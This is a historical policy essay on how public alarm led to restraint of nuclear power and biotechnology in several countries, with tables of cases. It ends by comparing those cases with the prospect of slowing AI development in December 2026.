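Austria's parliament unanimously ordered a nuclear plant, and construction began at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, in April 1972. In 1976 a government campaign to explain the benefits and safety of nuclear power set off a public argument, and large demonstrations followed in 1977. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky then put the finished plant to a referendum, which he expected to win. On 5 November 1978, voters rejected opening it by 1,606,777 to 1,576,709, on a turnout of 64%. The plant would have opened if about 15,000 people had voted the other way. Kreisky had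 hinted that he would resign if he lost, so some conservatives probably voted against him more than against the reactor.

Despite that tiny margin, the decision has lasted almost fifty years. Parliament banned nuclear power within six weeks, attempts to reverse the ban faded after Chernobyl, and parliament unanimously reaffirmed the policy in 1997. Austria could give up nuclear power fairly easily because it had plenty of hydroelectric power and only one reactor to lose.

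Every option in Sweden's referendum on 23 March 1980 was a plan to phase out nuclear power. The most popular, with 39.1% of the vote, would use all twelve reactors that were running, finished or under construction, and close them when the country could do without them. It also called for public ownership, and a similar option without public ownership got 18.9%. Another 38.7% voted to close the six running reactors within ten years. Parliament set 2010 as the deadline for closing all the reactors, but by 1985 all twelve were running, twice as many as on the day of the vote.

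Chernobyl briefly revived Sweden's phase-out. Fallout landed heavily on parts of the country, and Mehic (2023), in *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents*, found that voters in those areas were more likely to choose the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. That year parliament decided to close two reactors in the mid-1990s, but it dropped the plan in 1991. The state eventually forced only two reactors to close, both at Barsebäck, in 1999 and 2005. They stood 20 kilometres from Copenhagen, and the Danish government had long pressed Sweden to shut them. In 2010, the year by which the last reactor was supposed to close, parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors. By the end of 2020 the owners had closed four more, mainly because the reactors were losing money.

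On 8 November 1987, eighteen months after Chernobyl, Italians voted on whether to repeal three technical laws about nuclear power. The laws let the government choose plant sites when regions failed to, provided payments to towns that accepted plants, and let the state electricity company take part in nuclear projects abroad. Each repeal won between 72% and 81% of the vote. The referendum did not cover closing the existing reactors, but governments took the result as a rejection of nuclear power and closed them all by 1990.

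In 2008 Silvio Berlusconi's government tried to revive nuclear power in Italy, with plans for as many as ten reactors. Opponents forced another referendum, held on 12 and 13 June 2011, three months after Fukushima, and 94% voted to repeal the law that allowed new plants. That figure exaggerates the agreement, because an Italian referendum counts only if more than half the electorate votes, which gave supporters of nuclear power a good reason to stay at home. But turnout was about 57%, so slightly more than half of all eligible Italians voted against nuclear power, a share that few parties ever win in an election.

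### Germany's Greens and a regional election

German opponents had courts, state governments and a party of their own, but no national referendum. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the southwest. A court halted the work, and the plant was never built. In 1988 a federal court voided the building permit of the Mülheim-Kärlich reactor, which was already running, and the reactor shut down permanently. Germany's electoral system gives seats in parliament to any party with 5% of the vote. The Greens first won seats in 1983 and joined a coalition government with the Social Democrats in 1998. Ending nuclear power was one of their main demands, and in 2002 the coalition passed a phase-out law.

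Chancellor Angela Merkel's conservative coalition weakened that law in 2010, extending the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. Three days after the Fukushima accident began, she suspended the extension for three months, and the government then ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down. Baden-Württemberg, a rich state with four reactors, was due to vote on 27 March. According to leaked minutes, the economy minister, Rainer Brüderle, told industrialists that the coming state elections were putting pressure on politicians, so their decisions were not always rational. He disputed the minutes.

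Merkel's party had governed Baden-Württemberg since 1953. It still came first, with 39%, but the Greens doubled their share to 24% and could form a majority with the Social Democrats, who had 23%. Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green to lead a German state. Fukushima was only part of the reason, since a very expensive railway project in Stuttgart had also angered voters. But politicians could see that a party with a clear anti-nuclear position had taken a conservative stronghold. On 30 June the federal parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close eight reactors permanently and the other nine by the end of 2022.

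German voters put electoral pressure on their government of a kind that American voters have not yet put on officials over the pace of AI. They had a party that differed from its rivals on nuclear power, and an election fell sixteen days after the Fukushima accident. Merkel also didn't have to invent a policy in a crisis, because she could return to a law that the Social Democrats and Greens had worked out years earlier. The last three reactors closed on 15 April 2023, three and a half months late, after Russia had cut off most of Germany's gas.

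### Why French opponents mostly failed

France, which imported about three-quarters of its energy, began its large nuclear program in March 1974, after an Arab oil embargo sharply raised fuel prices. Prime Minister Pierre Messmer's government announced a long series of similar reactors without asking parliament to vote. Électricité de France (EDF), the state-owned power company, ordered, built and operated them. Because the state backed EDF's debts, nervous investors couldn't stop a plant as they could in the United States. National officials granted the permits after non-binding public inquiries. Local councils had no veto, and courts seldom interrupted construction.

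Opponents did poorly in parliament too. French elections use single-member districts with two rounds of voting, which left the Greens with few seats or none. The Communist Party and EDF's largest union supported nuclear power, so the left was divided. In July 1977 tens of thousands of people marched on Creys-Malville, where an experimental reactor called Superphénix was under construction. A police grenade killed one marcher, and the work continued.

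French opponents won when they had the kind of political opening that existed in Germany. After violent local protests at Plogoff, in Brittany, François Mitterrand promised to cancel the plant planned there, and he cancelled it when he became president in 1981. Before the 1997 election, the Socialists made a pact with the Greens that included closing the Superphénix reactor, and their coalition closed it after winning. Another agreement between the two parties led to a 2015 law to cut nuclear power from about three-quarters of French electricity to half by 2025. Two old reactors closed in 2020, but parliament abandoned the target in 2023. These cases suggest that French institutions mattered more than any unusual public calm about radiation.

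Dependence on imported energy gave French governments a reason to persist with nuclear power, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Italy also imported most of its energy and gave up. Energy dependence does seem to matter across countries. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) found that the slowdown after Chernobyl was stronger in democracies with large reserves of coal, oil or gas. Ukraine, where the accident happened, still relied on nuclear power for more than half its electricity decades later, according to the Kennan Institute, a research centre on the region. It had few affordable alternatives apart from Russian fuel.

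### Japan's shutdown without a vote

Before 2011, Japan resembled France. It had little fuel of its own, a government committed to nuclear power and 54 reactors. By May 2012, none were running. Japanese reactors have to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and by custom a company asks the governor and the local town for consent before restarting one after a serious problem. After Fukushima, many local leaders refused or delayed, so each reactor that stopped for inspection stayed off. Opponents didn't need a majority in parliament, because local leaders could keep a reactor closed by withholding consent.

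In September 2012, Japan's governing Democratic Party adopted a goal of ending nuclear power by the 2030s. Polls had found that most people wanted to give up nuclear power, but three months later the party lost badly to the Liberal Democratic Party, which was the most favourable to restarting reactors. Voters seem to have cared more about the economy and the government's general record.

Even so, the new government couldn't simply turn the reactors back on. A new regulator demanded expensive protection against earthquakes and tsunamis. Two reactors ran for about a year from July 2012, but the first to meet the new standards didn't restart until August 2015. In 2016 a district court ordered a running reactor at Takahama to stop, though a higher court later lifted the order. By the end of 2025, 14 reactors had restarted under the new standards, while companies had retired 21. Many of the retired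 reactors were old or damaged, or would have cost too much to upgrade, so public opposition accounts for only part of the loss.

### Did Three Mile Island end nuclear power in the United States?

The dates of reactor orders and cancellations make it hard to believe that Three Mile Island ended reactor construction in the United States, although Americans often blame the accident. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) lists how many reactors electricity companies ordered and cancelled each year.

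| Year | Ordered | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

By 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident, US reactor orders had fallen 90% from their 1973 level, and 52 of the 100 cancellations came before 1979. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, add that companies later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973.

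Weak demand was probably the largest cause. Until the early 1970s Americans used about 7% more electricity each year, so power companies planned to double their capacity in a decade. After the oil shocks, growth fell to around 3%. Companies normally keep 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand requires, but from 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30% more. Interest rates then rose to around 20%, which especially raised the cost of plants that took many years to build before they earned anything. When companies explained why they had cancelled reactors, they cited lower demand forecasts for about half of them, trouble raising money for 44 and changing regulation for 37, often giving several reasons for the same plant. Over the same period they cancelled only 39 plants that burned coal, oil or gas. Weak demand affected those plants too, but reactors took longer to build and their final cost was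 harder to predict.

These explanations understate the effect of public opposition, which could itself make a reactor more expensive. In July 1971 a federal court ruled, in a case brought by opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that regulators had to consider environmental harm beyond radiation. The decision helped create a backlog of licences and raised their cost. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) reports that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. This is only a correlation, but differences in wages or land prices should have affected both kinds of plant. Some of nuclear power's "economic" failure was therefore probably political, though nobody has measured how much.

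Three Mile Island made these problems worse. Regulators issued no operating licences for ten months and began to require approved evacuation plans. The new rule gave local governments a way to block even a finished plant. At Shoreham, on Long Island, a company spent more than $5 billion on a reactor, but the county refused to take part in any evacuation plan. In 1989 the company agreed to close the reactor, which had never entered commercial service.

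The Three Mile Island accident changed public opinion less than its fame suggests. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than 40 polls from the following months. In October 1978, supporters of building more plants outnumbered opponents by 26 points. That lead fell to one point just after the accident, recovered to 19 by August 1979 and stood at 12 in January 1980. Most people had already turned against having a reactor in their own community before the accident, by 56% to 35%. After it, between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were answered, but only 15% to 20% wanted to close every plant and build no more. Polls about AI show a similar gap between support for a pause and support for an end to research.

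Support later fell again and was no longer a majority by the early 1980s, according to *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. Yet 76% of members of Congress still favoured expanding nuclear power in March 1982. Opponents did better in the states, which decide whether a power plant is needed and how much companies may charge for electricity. In 1976 voters in seven states rejected restrictions on reactors, but California's legislature passed restrictions that year to head off a stricter ballot measure. Voters then approved restrictions in Oregon in 1980 and in Massachusetts in 1982. Oregon's vote helped persuade a company to cancel its planned Pebble Springs reactor.

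Some researchers still give the Three Mile Island accident most of the blame. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue that it halted the growth of the American fleet and led to decades of stagnation. But orders had collapsed before the accident, so it can't have caused that collapse. It may well have prevented a recovery, since a company considering a new reactor in 1985 had to expect hostile neighbours, new rules and cautious lenders. However, few companies would have wanted a new reactor then, because there was so much spare capacity.

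Claims about Chernobyl have similar timing problems. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) find that the average democracy with nuclear power added about one reactor a year before the accident and less than one every two years afterwards. The decline was much smaller in other countries. But the paper counts reactors from when they begin operating, and American companies had stopped ordering them in 1978, so the American total would have levelled off around the time of the accident even if it had not happened. The paper has stronger evidence that public fear after the accident helped groups that already had a reason to oppose reactors. After 1986, members of Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies voted against nuclear power more often, which had not been true before. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners'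 unions began to speak against it more.

### Reversals since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made energy scarce and expensive in Europe, and several governments reconsidered nuclear power. France had announced plans for six new reactors two weeks before the invasion. Belgium, which had passed a law in 2003 to close all its reactors by 2025, kept two open and repealed the law in 2025. In 2023 Sweden changed its goal from fully renewable electricity to electricity free of fossil fuels, so that new reactors would count, and Japan allowed some reactors to run for more than 60 years. Italy's cabinet approved a bill in 2025 to permit nuclear power again, despite two referendums against it.

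The American reversal includes Three Mile Island itself. The plant's undamaged reactor restarted in 1985 and closed in September 2019, when cheap natural gas was pushing many American reactors out of business (Physics Today's *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close* lists the other causes). In 2024 its owner said it would reopen the reactor to power Microsoft's data centers.

Restrictions on nuclear power lasted best where they left no working reactors. Sweden and Belgium set closing dates many years ahead, and later governments dropped those dates while most of the reactors still worked. Austria never opened its plant and has kept its ban. In Germany, companies are dismantling the closed reactors, so a government that wanted nuclear power back would probably have to build new ones, which could take more than a decade.

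## When did public fear restrain biotechnology?

The first people to ask for a halt in biotechnology were scientists who did the research, whereas most opponents of nuclear power worked outside the industry. City councillors, national governments and three US presidents later restricted other parts of biology, sometimes because voters were frightened and sometimes before most voters had heard of the subject.

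| Restraint | What it stopped | How long | Cost to its supporters | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' voluntary halt | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | July 1974 to February 1975 | Months of delay to their own research | Laboratories mostly waited |
| Cambridge moratorium | Riskier gene splicing in one city | July 1976 to February 1977 | Very little for most residents | Some to other laboratories |
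| European moratorium | New approvals of genetically modified crops | October 1998 to May 2004 | Little for shoppers, a trade dispute for governments | The Americas |
| Human cloning bans | Cloned babies and, in some countries, cloned embryos for research | From the 1990s, still in force | Almost none | Embryo research to countries that allowed it |
| US funding pause | Federal money for some experiments on flu, SARS and MERS viruses | October 2014 to December 2017 | Very little outside a few laboratories | About half the halted projects resumed under exemptions |

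### Biologists halt their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join a piece of DNA from one organism to the DNA of another, making what they called recombinant DNA. A bacterium that received it would copy it at every division, and might make whatever substance the new gene coded for. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned to object, and Berg put off that part of the experiment. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) gives a detailed history of the dispute that followed. Donald Fredrickson took part in the dispute as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biological research, a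 post he took up in 1975.

Better enzymes soon made gene splicing much easier. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes the committee as saying that putting other animal DNA into bacteria should "not be undertaken lightly". Nobody had fallen ill, and the committee was asking fellow scientists to defer the experiments because of a danger that might not exist.

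About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide what to do next. Berg chose the guests, nearly all of them molecular biologists, and 16 journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. On the third evening lawyers explained who might be liable if an experiment made someone ill, which made the scientists more eager to reach an agreement. The next morning an overwhelming majority voted to end the pause and proceed with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped to call the pause and now wanted to end it without such detailed restrictions.

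Asilomar restarted most recombinant DNA research, though it is often remembered as the meeting that stopped it. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended matching precautions to each experiment's estimated risk, but it ruled out some experiments, such as those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. It also acknowledged that many of the hazards might turn out to be less serious or less likely than the participants suspected.

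### Harvard's laboratory and the Cambridge city council

Science for the People, a left-wing group that included molecular biologists, sent the Asilomar conference an open letter asking for public participation and a longer halt. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the participants had been making public policy in private, according to *Germ-line gene editing*. The scientists left Asilomar believing they had calmed the public. Time's *Doomsday* reported in 1977 that they had instead increased its fears, because newspapers that had ignored the subject began to print scare headlines.

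On 23 June 1976 NIH issued guidelines that sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from P1, which required good practice in an ordinary laboratory, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and elaborate ventilation. The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that other federal agencies then adopted the guidelines and that most companies chose to comply.

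That same evening the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on a P3 laboratory that Harvard University planned to build. Mayor Alfred Vellucci had learned of it from a local weekly's report on an argument among Harvard's own biologists. He was a longtime opponent of the university and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking. According to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople.

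Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that Vellucci's lasting contribution was to treat gene splicing as a local public health issue. A city council had no say over national research policy, but Massachusetts law gave towns broad powers against anything that might injure their residents' health. Vellucci asked why Harvard wanted to do this work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country, and what would happen if something got into the sewers.

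On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The council also asked for a citizens' board to study the risks. The city manager wrote in an August 1976 letter that he had rejected filling the board with supporters and opponents of the research (City of Cambridge, 1976). The board's eight members included physicians, an ex-mayor, neighbourhood leaders and a sociologist close to Science for the People.

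In January 1977 the board recommended that the research continue, with some precautions beyond those in the NIH guidelines. Vellucci still wanted a ban but couldn't win the votes for one. In February he and the rest of the council voted unanimously for an ordinance based on the board's advice, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. The ordinance prohibited P4 work and set up a city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees. Time described the new standards as only slightly stricter than the federal ones. The board's members had months to study the subject and no research grants to lose. Like most Americans in polls about AI, they preferred safety rules to a ban.

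The delay mattered a good deal to the scientists, but the restrictions changed where and how they worked more than whether they worked. David Baltimore, a Nobel prize-winning virologist who had helped to organise Asilomar, complained to his superiors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that the city prohibited experiments NIH allowed. Harvard biologists borrowed laboratory space at MIT, in New York and farther away while they waited for their own laboratory. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard scientist who was trying to make bacteria produce insulin, took experiments to Porton Down, a British military laboratory. A rival team working with the company Genentech built its insulin gene chemically, so the strict rules for human DNA did not apply, and announced success in 1978.

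Settled rules later attracted companies to Cambridge. In 1980 the biotechnology firm Biogen considered several places near Boston and chose Cambridge, partly because, as one of its executives put it, "the battle [...] has been fought" there. The Genetics Institute, another new firm, tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, but met so much opposition that it gave up on the site and settled in Cambridge instead. By then Vellucci wanted the taxes and jobs. The firm's chief executive recalled that Vellucci warned him privately before a public hearing in 1982 that he would "roast" him at the hearing, but added that he wanted the company to come.

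Scheffler concludes that local rules helped the industry grow, and GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) says the hearings paved the way for Cambridge to become the world centre of biotechnology research. These accounts probably give the rules too much credit. Biogen's scientific advisers insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT, which would have drawn companies to the city anyway. The evidence does show that strict rules did not drive the industry away once companies knew what the rules were.

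### Why Congress passed no law

In 1977 a federal law regulating recombinant DNA research seemed likely. Fredrickson counts 12 bills in the Congress of 1977 and 1978 in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. Their proposals ranged from licensing laboratories to a complete moratorium until the risks had been assessed. One major bill got through committee in each chamber, but neither reached a floor vote.

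Many of the scientists who had raised the alarm now urged Congress not to act on it. In February 1977 NIH invited leading scientists to read the proposed penalties, and scientific organisations began to lobby hard against the bills. Legislators also disagreed over whether a federal law should override stricter local ones. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, Harvard supported a House bill with strong language on federal standards, then withdrew its support when an amendment weakened that language. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes the bills' failure to these divisions, while Fredrickson stresses the scientists' appeals. Both explanations could be right, since a divided Congress is easier to lobby.

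The experiments were also starting to look less dangerous. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what they knew about K-12, the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of the experiments. They thought it very unlikely that anyone could turn the strain into an epidemic germ. Fredrickson admits that the biologists who wrote the first guidelines should have consulted experts on infection much earlier. By 1978 the experiments had been running for several years without making anyone ill.

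NIH relaxed its guidelines in January 1979 and twice more in 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted most work with K-12. Some critics attribute this to commercial pressure, because companies had begun to see the technique's value. That is plausible for the later changes, but it doesn't explain the defeat of the 1977 bills, when the biotechnology industry barely existed. Some public unease outlasted the dispute. In a survey published by the Office of Technology Assessment (1987), 24% of Americans said both that humans should not interfere with nature and that they would prefer that nobody had learned how to alter cells. By then no sizeable organised campaign was pressing Congress to act on such views.

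### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have added or altered, usually so that the plant kills insects or survives a weedkiller. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996. By 2004, GM varieties made up about 85% of the country's soybeans and nearly half its maize. The European Union (EU) had approved 18 GM plants by October 1998 and then approved no more for over five years.

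Some EU governments imposed this moratorium by blocking approvals of new crops, without a European law. Approval needed 62 of the 87 votes that member governments held on a committee, according to BioWorld, so governments with 26 votes could block it. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which together had 30 votes, declared that they would suspend new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food supply. GMWatch's *Commission approves Syngenta's maize* (2004), a chronology on a campaign website, adds that Belgium and Austria later joined them. Opponents of GM crops therefore needed to win over only a minority of governments. A comparable minority in the US Congress could have blocked a new law against GM crops, but it couldn't have stopped regulators from approving the crops under existing laws.

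GM crops reached Europe at a bad time for the companies selling them. For years British ministers had assured the public that beef was safe despite an epidemic of mad cow disease. In March 1996 they announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from it. That autumn the first American GM soybeans arrived at European ports, already mixed with ordinary ones. The beef scandal had given people reason to doubt official assurances about food, though it had no scientific connection to GM crops. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010) attributes a general crisis of confidence in the 1990s to mad cow disease, contaminated blood and other regulatory failures.

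Mad cow disease can't be the whole explanation. Support for biotechnology had been falling since 1991 and reached a low of 41% in 1999, according to CORDIS's *Europeans becoming more optimistic about biotechnology, survey finds*. Europeans also kept supporting medical uses of biotechnology, which the same governments regulated. In *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU*, Gaskell argues that people support an application only if they find it useful. The first GM crops saved farmers trouble but gave shoppers no benefit they could notice, so even a small risk seemed not worth taking.

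Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, shows that the opposition lasted. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) reports that 58% of people with firm views opposed GM food and 42% supported it. In 2010 opponents outnumbered supporters by three to one, and no country had a majority in favour. The European Commission finds a general decline in support between 1996 and 2010, but the drop between these two results doesn't measure it, because the 2005 figure includes only people who answered all four questions in a set. Americans saw GM food as much more beneficial and less risky than Europeans did. The two groups differed much less on biotechnology in general, which 71% of Americans supported in 2005, according to *Public Attitudes About Specific S&T-Related Issues*.

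Supermarkets turned these opinions into commercial pressure. In 1996 two British chains began selling a cheap, clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes, and it sold well at first. But as newspapers and campaigners took up GM food, the chains competed to promise food without GM ingredients. By the end of 1999 most large British supermarkets had removed these ingredients from their own-brand products. They lost almost nothing by doing so, because ordinary soya and maize were easy to buy. American shoppers had no such choice, since the United States didn't require labels and most people ate GM ingredients without knowing it.

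In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization (WTO). American officials said the moratorium was costing their maize growers about $300 million a year. The EU meanwhile adopted the labelling and tracing rules that the five governments had demanded. On 19 May 2004, after ministers had failed to agree, the European Commission approved imports of Bt11, a GM sweetcorn, on its own authority. The Independent reported that Britain supported the approval because it feared a trade dispute. DW noted that most European consumers were still opposed.

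The United States continued its case, and in 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the moratorium had caused undue delay. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe. The ruling made little difference in shops, because by then few people bought products with a GM label. Hardly any European farmers other than maize growers in Spain and Portugal plant GM crops today, and a 2015 law lets each country ban them. Fear of GM food thus had its most lasting effects through labels and shoppers' choices, after the moratorium had ended.

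Europe's restraint had large gaps. Bt11 maize had been legal in animal feed and processed food since 1998, and European livestock ate imported GM soya throughout, so meat and milk stayed cheap. Companies kept planting GM crops in North and South America. Field trials in Europe fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001, and in 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States. Scientists and seed companies in Europe were hurt most by the restrictions, and most of the people who had demanded them hardly noticed any harm to themselves.

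### Human cloning after Dolly

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. They had replaced the nucleus of one sheep's egg with the nucleus of a cell from another sheep. It took them 277 such eggs to produce one living lamb. In principle the same method could produce a genetic twin of an existing person. In 2001 Gallup found that 88% of Americans thought cloning humans was morally wrong and 7% thought it was morally acceptable.

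Within days President Bill Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off. Many other countries banned it. Germany's 1990 embryo law already covered cloning, Japan passed a law in 2000, and Britain rushed one through parliament in 2001 after a court found a gap in its rules. More than a dozen American states also banned human cloning, but Congress never did.

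Congress failed to outlaw human cloning because the technique has two uses. A scientist can put a cloned embryo into a womb to make a baby, or take stem cells from it to study disease, which destroys the embryo. Almost every legislator wanted to outlaw the first use. Opponents of abortion wanted to outlaw both, and argued that banning only the first would require scientists to destroy every embryo they cloned. Supporters of medical research wanted to keep the second legal.

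This can block a law that nearly everyone wants. Suppose that 45 of 100 senators want to ban both uses, 45 want to ban only cloned babies, and ten want no ban. A bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. If each group of 45 prefers no law to the other's law, neither bill gets more than 45 votes, although 90 senators want cloned babies banned.

The votes followed this pattern. In February 1998, 42 senators voted to end debate on a broad ban, 18 short of the number needed. The House of Representatives passed bans on both uses in 2001, by 265 votes to 162, and again in 2003, but the Senate voted on neither. A narrower House bill against cloned babies failed in 2007. The United Nations split the same way and settled for a non-binding declaration in 2005.

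Voters never punished anyone for the failure, because few would have chosen a candidate on the issue and both sides could truthfully say they had tried to ban cloned babies. No one has credibly shown that they cloned a human being, even in places without a law. Dolly's creators had needed so many attempts that trying the method on people would have been reckless, and hardly anyone wanted a cloned child. It is therefore hard to say how much the bans restrained anyone, though they may have deterred a few publicity-seekers and kept respectable scientists from investigating how to make the method safer.

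Laws had a clearer effect on research with cloned embryos. Scientists pursued it in Britain and South Korea, where it was legal, though the most famous South Korean results were fraudulent. In the United States, they could do it with private money in states that permitted it, and a team in Oregon finally obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013. By then Japanese scientists had found a way to make similar cells from ordinary skin, so researchers had much less need for cloning.

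### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

Some virologists alter viruses to learn which changes would make the viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. People often call this gain-of-function research, although the term also covers many harmless experiments. In 2011 teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered a deadly bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared an accident or a terrorist copying the method. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such work, which they extended to a year.

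The government stepped in after a run of accidents in its own laboratories. In the summer of 2014 dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH building. That July a group of scientists calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group called for a halt to experiments that might create new pandemic germs. On 17 October the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for research likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals.

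Experts and officials drove this decision, and the public had little to do with it. The accidents made the news, but no large movement demanded a pause, and few voters knew what gain-of-function research was. The pause also affected few people. It initially halted 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them continue. Officials lifted it in December 2017, under President Donald Trump, and replaced it with a special review of the riskiest proposals. Only a handful of projects went through that review.

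The pause applied only to federal funding, so private and foreign laboratories could continue the experiments with other money. Its definition of which experiments were covered was also open to dispute. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause didn't cover bat coronavirus experiments it was partly funding at a laboratory in Wuhan, China. That decision drew little attention until the Covid-19 pandemic began in the same city in 2019.

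Covid turned a specialists' dispute into a political one. Scientists still disagree over whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory, but in early 2023 about two-thirds of Americans told YouGov that it had probably or definitely come from a Chinese laboratory. Many Republican politicians blamed American officials for funding dangerous research there. In May 2024 President Joe Biden's administration issued stricter government-wide rules on such research, which took effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to write a replacement policy within 120 days. By summer NIH had suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, but the September deadline passed without a new policy.

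Public opinion had more influence in 2025 than in 2014, though mostly through the Republican Party. Trump had promised his supporters a reckoning over the pandemic, and suspending the research let him offer one with almost no sacrifice on their part. Polls about where Covid came from don't show that most Americans wanted the research stopped, and the issue was never among voters' main concerns. Experts were also divided. Some had wanted tighter limits for a decade, while others warned that such a broad order would delay vaccines and treatments. As in 2014, the first restrictions were on federal funding. For research without federal funding, the order only required officials to propose a system of oversight.

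## Could public pressure slow AI soon enough after a warning?

In the nuclear and biotechnology cases, restraint came between three days and more than nine years after public alarm, and sometimes it never came. Delay matters more for AI than it did in most of those cases, because if AI systems are about to take over much of AI research, a law passed three years later may regulate a change that has already happened.

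The table compares nine of those cases with AI in December 2026. Many of the entries are judgements, especially the date when the alarm began.

| Case | Visible harm | Local target | Rival state | Strength of those who gained | Where opponents could block it | Time from alarm to restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | None yet | None | Soviet Union | Strong | Almost nowhere | No restraint |
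| Atmospheric nuclear tests | Fallout | None | Soviet Union | Strong, but could test underground | Few places | 9 years 5 months to the treaty |
| Sentinel missile defense | None | Suburban sites | Soviet Union, China | Strong | Votes on money in Congress | 4 months to move it, 3½ years to limit it |
| Nuclear freeze | None | None | Soviet Union | Strong | Few places | No freeze; 7 years to a treaty on some missiles |
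| German reactors after Fukushima | Meltdowns in Japan | Reactors | None | Moderate | Parliament, states, courts | 3 days to a suspension, 16 weeks to a closure law |
| French reactors | None at home | Reactors | None | Very strong | Few places | A few cancellations over decades |
| Gene splicing in Cambridge | None | Harvard's laboratory | None | Weak in city politics | City council | 2 weeks |
| GM crops in Europe | None from the crops | Few | None | Weak in Europe | A minority of governments | About 2 years |
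| US virus experiments | Laboratory accidents | None | None | Weak | Federal grants | 3 to 4 months |
| AI, December 2026 | Hacked companies | Data centers | China | Very strong | Local permits, but few places for research itself | No limit on pace yet |

Four restraints each came within about four months: moving the Sentinel missiles, suspending the German reactor extensions, halting gene splicing in Cambridge and pausing the virus grants. In each case, somebody already had the power to stop the activity and only had to use it. Germany's response was slower than this suggests, because protesters had occupied the reactor site at Wyhl 36 years before the closure law.

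Limits took longest where a rival state was involved. None of the four weapons cases produced a limit on the weapon itself in under three years. Visible harm made less difference. Fallout led to a treaty only after nine years, while officials acted on Sentinel and gene splicing before either had hurt anyone. Nine well-known cases can't establish causes, and they mostly leave out alarms that faded without any result, because few people remember them.

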